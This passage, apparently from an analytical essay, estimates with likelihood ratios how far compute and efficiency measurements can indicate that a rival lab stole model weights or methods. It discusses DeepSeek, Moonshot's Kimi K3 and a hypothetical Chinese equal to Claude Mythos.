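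Heavy chip buying with little gain is evidence against a stolen model in public use. If a lab triples its chips and its models don't improve, its efficiency will seem to fall from 3 to 1 to an outsider who assumes it trains on all of them. The cause may be failed experiments, customers using the new chips, or a large model that isn't finished. This is common among rich companies. Nathan Lambert's *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (July 2026) ranked the best models of Meta and Google DeepMind below those of Moonshot and Zhipu, although Meta and Google have far more money. A lab secretly running a stolen model would also buy chips and show no gain, but so many honest labs do this that the pattern is hardly a reason for suspicion.

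### How much a measurement favours theft

The worked example makes it possible to put numbers on some of these judgements. Suppose outsiders know the rival's training compute to within a factor of 3 and the effective compute of its model to within a factor of 2. If each factor is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale and the two errors are independent, the error in apparent efficiency is

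σ = √((log₁₀ 3)² + (log₁₀ 2)²) ≈ 0.56

or a factor of about 3.7. If the errors follow a bell curve and the measured efficiency falls exactly where a theft predicts, the likelihood ratio in favour of the theft is

LR = exp(d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the two predictions on the log₁₀ scale. The likelihood ratio is the number by which the observation multiplies the odds of theft.

The predicted efficiency is 9 after a complete theft of methods and 3 without a theft, so d is 0.48. A measured efficiency of 9 therefore favours theft by a ratio of only about 1.4. It favours a threefold saving from distillation, or a threefold undercount of the rival's chips, by the same ratio, so it can't distinguish either from stolen methods.

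Measuring more models would help, but slowly. Even if the measurement errors were independent, an investigator would need nine models, each measured at 9 when the lab's own methods should have given 3, to reach a ratio of 20. The errors are not independent, because an outsider who has miscounted a lab's chips will misjudge all its models in the same direction. A rival that releases one flagship every six months would also take four years to release nine, and its own research would have tripled its efficiency long before then.

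For stolen weights, a measured efficiency of 900 against a prediction of 3 gives a d of 2.48 and a ratio of about 15,000. The ratio is that high partly because of the assumption that the thief spent exactly 10^25 FLOP on adaptation. The thief could have spent much less, or used every chip it had, so the prediction could be anywhere from 90 to 1.4 million. Spreading the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale lowers the ratio to about 5,000.

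### Why the large ratio is misleading

A ratio of 15,000 depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where a 300-fold overestimate should happen less than once in 100,000 times. Real estimates go badly wrong much more often. The lab may have built on someone else's model without saying so, as Cursor did with Composer 2. It may also have forwarded test questions to another company's model, or trained on the test.

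The calculation also treats every honest lab as having an efficiency of exactly 3. The spread that Mertens and colleagues found between models corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.3-fold. Adding that to the measurement error raises σ from 0.56 to 0.85 and lowers the ratio from 15,000 to about 70. The new ratio is probably too low, since flagship models vary less than the models in their sample and part of the spread is measurement error. But the drop shows that the result depends almost entirely on how often honest labs produce extreme values, which nobody has measured.

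It is safer to estimate that frequency directly. Suppose that innocent causes of all kinds produce a mismatch this large for 2% of the models that investigators examine. Even if every weight thief produced one, the likelihood ratio could be no higher than

1 / 0.02 = 50

Better measurements of compute can raise this limit only if they also rule out some of the innocent causes. An investigator who has a ratio of 50 and wants a higher one should look for an undisclosed base model or undeclared chips rather than refine the FLOP estimate.

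The probability of theft also depends on how likely theft seemed before the evidence was considered. Suppose an investigator initially thought there was a 1% chance that a particular model was a stolen copy, or odds of 1 to 99. A ratio of 50, which allows for honest explanations that nobody thought of, raises the odds to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. The ratio of 15,000, which doesn't allow for them, would raise the probability to over 99%.

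The 1% is invented, and a reader might start higher because of the labs' poor defences or lower because no case has been confirmed. The 34% is a ceiling because it is calculated as if all weight thieves release what they steal. If half of them kept the model private, the ratio would be at most 25 and the probability about 20%.

### The University of Virginia's assessment of DeepSeek

Three months after R1 came out, the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (18 April 2025) concluded that there was no way to determine whether DeepSeek had stolen model weights, but that the lack of secondary indicators made theft unlikely. It added that weight files are massive and that probably only the victim would notice a theft. On methods, it found "no straightforward way to test" whether a company was using stolen stages of model development.

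The conclusion about weights is reasonable, but the stated reason for it is weak. Missing indicators count against a theft only to the extent that a theft would have produced them. If probably only the victim would notice, outsiders should expect to find nothing whether or not a theft occurred. Suppose one theft in five would leave a sign visible to outsiders, and honest labs never show such a sign. Finding none multiplies the odds of theft by 0.8, so a prior of 1% becomes 0.8%. The judgment that theft is "unlikely" therefore rests almost entirely on the analysts' starting assumption. The size of the files isn't much of an obstacle either, since a few terabytes is little data for a modern data centre.

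The assessment names some secondary indicators (power consumption, materials and staffing), but it offers them as clues to whether a company is using export-controlled chips. They make sense for that purpose because more chips take more electricity, equipment and people. The analysts argue that looking for these signs may be more productive than trying to infer the hardware from a finished model. They could not confirm DeepSeek's claim to have used 2,048 H800s, but they calculated that its methods could have achieved the reported efficiency on that hardware.

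The same clues are little help in detecting stolen weights, because a copy can run on one server. If anything, their absence would be suspicious when a lab claims to have trained a frontier model, since it should have used the electricity and employed the people needed to train one.

Power use could help to test a claim about a very large training run, but not one about DeepSeek's V3. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s needed roughly 3 megawatts, a small load for a data centre, which an outsider could easily miss. The source lab's run in the example would take about 450 megawatts, which would be hard to hide.

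DeepSeek's own record is better evidence against weight theft than the lack of indicators is, because V3's compute showed no anomaly for stolen weights to explain. An American lab could also have compared V3's published weights with its own. Several of the more reliable tests for this appeared only after the assessment, so "no way to determine" is still true for the public but no longer true for a source lab.

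The judgement about methods has held up better. The analysts point out that many proprietary systems use ideas from published research. They considered repeating DeepSeek's work on H800s to see whether its claimed 45-fold training speedup was real, but decided that this would be slow and expensive. A successful repetition would show that the methods work on those chips, but not where DeepSeek got them.

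They thought DeepSeek had probably used distillation, but mainly because it had the incentive and the means. As a test, they proposed distilling several known models into freshly pretrained ones and looking for traces of each teacher in its students' language. This would provide the base rates that accusations of distillation have generally lacked.

### Kimi K3, a jump with an ordinary explanation

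Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the best recent case to test against the table, because its weights are public and reporters have looked into its chips. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet released. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests on Moonshot's own list, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

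There appears to be no published count of the tokens Moonshot trained K3 on, so any estimate of its training compute is rough. *Kimi K2* gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the earlier model. If K3 trained on between 15.5 and 50 trillion, the 6ND rule with Moonshot AI's figure of 104 billion active parameters gives

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.55 to 5 × 10^13) ≈ 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The reported cluster could have done that. H200s do arithmetic at about the same speed as H100s, so 20,000 of them would need between two weeks and three months, depending on the number of tokens and whether each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second or half that. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but these figures don't imply that a training run is missing.

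The claimed gain in efficiency is ordinary too. Moonshot says that a new architecture and better training and data recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier. That is slightly below the standard threefold gain a year. With 3 to 10 times as much training compute as well, K3 would have between 8 and 26 times K2's effective compute. The worked example assumes ninefold growth a year. The 2.5 figure is Moonshot's own, but the company had little reason to understate it when announcing a new model.

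#### How far behind it was

The size of the remaining gap depends on the test. On an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier. On Epoch AI's index, a preliminary score of 155.5 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems, K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Lambert estimated that Chinese or open models generally were three to five months behind, down from a debated six to nine.

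Epoch AI's index is the better guide to overall ability, and it shows hardly any jump. The long-run trends put Chinese models 6.1 months behind, so K3 was between 0.8 and 1.7 months ahead of trend. At ninefold growth a year, even 1.7 months amounts to a factor of only 1.4, which is far too small to detect. An updated DeepSeek model scored 154.4 in the same month, only a point below K3.

K3 may also have made Moonshot's research look closer to the frontier than it was. scaling01 suspects that American labs were holding back their strongest models for legal and safety reasons, and notes that the models K3 competed with may have been smaller than K3. If they were smaller, Moonshot matched some of them by building a bigger model, which is the opposite of an efficiency anomaly.

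#### Where the table points

Stolen weights are a poor explanation for K3. A copy normally keeps its original's architecture, and K3's is unusual and has a public history. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at every word. Lambert traces it to an earlier Moonshot paper and, before that, to academic work from late 2024. Nobody has published a match between K3's weights and another model's either, although American labs have been able to download K3 and compare it with their own models since late July.

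Theft of methods is harder to judge, but published sources explain many of the methods used in K3. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot took one of its ways of saving memory from DeepSeek-V2 and adapted the way it shares work among specialised blocks from DeepSeek-V3, both public designs. The technical report also describes a lot of computing besides the main training run. Moonshot trained nine teacher models of its own and distilled them into the final one, and it created 51.2 million isolated test environments for reinforcement learning and evaluation. Most of this would have been unnecessary if Moonshot had stolen the weights, but it might have done all of it even with stolen methods.

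The evidence for undeclared compute is better, though the reports about Moonshot's chips don't fully agree. Bloomberg's sources said that Alibaba's 20,000 chips were H200s. Alibaba denied that they were H200s but didn't deny the deal. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that Moonshot also trained K3 on Blackwells, Nvidia's newer generation, in the data centres of two Chinese firms. Neither firm had enough, so Moonshot had to link servers across sites. A person familiar with the company told Bloomberg that it could also get Blackwells through Southeast Asia. Nobody has published how many Blackwells Moonshot had. If it had 10,000 and each did the work of two or three H100s, its compute was 2 to 2.5 times what an outsider would infer from the Alibaba cluster alone, and K3 would look more efficient than it was by the same factor.

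Moonshot's staff may also have got more computation out of the chips they had. The company says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run on the chips. Faster kernels let a cluster complete more operations in the same time, and outsiders who assume an average speed will mistake the extra computation for better training methods.

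Officials chose distillation as the explanation. Kratsios made his accusation about Fable on 22 July (Reuters, 2026) and published no evidence for it. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, he also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. Five days later, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) called the charge baseless and cited the extremely short interval between American and Chinese releases. The Moonshot employee who counted 15 days was making the same argument.

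That count is too short. scaling01 puts Fable's launch in early June, 37 days before K3's, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* also dates Fable's "first release" to June. Moonshot could have started collecting Fable's answers more than a month before K3 came out, which would have left more time to use them in post-training than Moonshot's defenders allowed. The accusation would also be harder to dismiss if it covered older Claude models, which Anthropic says Moonshot had been querying since before February.

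K3 did best in coding and agent tasks, which fits distillation and ordinary commercial priorities equally well. Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little at most. He cites the quality of Moonshot's team and says Chinese labs can put a larger share of their chips into training because they have fewer customers to serve. He admires the company and had visited it, so readers may want to discount his view a little. Even so, a larger training run, a normal year's progress in methods and some undercounted chips can account for K3's overall level without any help from Fable.

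K3's price is not evidence of a shortcut either. *DeepSeek R1* caused a stir partly because it was cheap to use, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot did not sell K3 as a discount product. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A company that had avoided the cost of training through theft could afford to charge less, but it would have had no reason to if it was short of inference chips.

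### A sudden Chinese equal to Claude Mythos

K3 scored well below Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026. If a Chinese model had suddenly equalled Mythos Preview, theft would have been a more likely explanation, though how much more likely would depend on when the model appeared.

scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's index. From the trend in Chinese models up to July, he expected one to reach that score around 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June. The trends for individual labs give earlier dates, 23 December for Moonshot and 31 December for Zhipu. Zhipu's co-founder Jie Tang had predicted in June that China would have such a model before the end of the year.

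If a Chinese lab had released a matching model on 7 May 2026, a month after Anthropic's announcement, it would have been ten months ahead of the national trend, or a factor of about 6 at ninefold growth a year. If we use the measurement errors above and assume that theft predicts exactly this result, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7. The same model on 7 December would be three months early, a factor of 1.7, and the ratio would be 1.1. So the compute figures alone would not have been strong evidence of theft, even for a match within a month. The real gap between the countries is much smaller than the thirtyfold gap in the worked example, and an undercount of chips combined with some distillation could account for most of it.

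Public access and timing would have mattered more than the size of the jump. In May, the public could not yet use any model of that level, so ordinary distillation would have been a poor explanation. That changed in June with the release of Fable 5, which scores about the same as Mythos Preview. A match within weeks would also have counted against recently stolen methods, because the lab would still have needed months to train a model with them. But Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, and the methods behind it must be older, so an earlier theft would have left enough time.

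A match before 7 April would have been more suspicious than one in May, because Anthropic had not yet shown other labs that such a capability was possible.

If the lab had published its weights, Anthropic could have compared them with its own and probably determined within days whether they were copied. If the lab had only sold access, Anthropic could still have checked the lab's model for rare mistakes that Mythos Preview makes and other models don't. Either result would have been much stronger evidence than a ratio of 2.7. If neither test had found a match, stolen methods and independent research would both have remained possible, as would a stolen copy that the lab used only for research.

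A match on one skill, like the one in building exploits that the House chairmen cited for Zhipu's model, would have shown less than an overall match. A lab can catch up on a single skill long before it catches up overall, and a rival had good reason to train for hacking because that skill made Mythos Preview famous.

Someone could have stolen the model even if no public Chinese equal had appeared, because a government that obtained it might keep it for its own hackers and researchers. ChinaTalk's writers imagined a home-grown Chinese Mythos and asked whether Beijing would let the public use it. Their estimates of the chance that the state would keep the real model to itself ranged from 10% to 45%. They also note that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of how much AI compute China has, because satellite pictures of data centres don't show which chips are inside or how busy they are. A stolen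 copy of Mythos Preview would need only a small part of one data centre.
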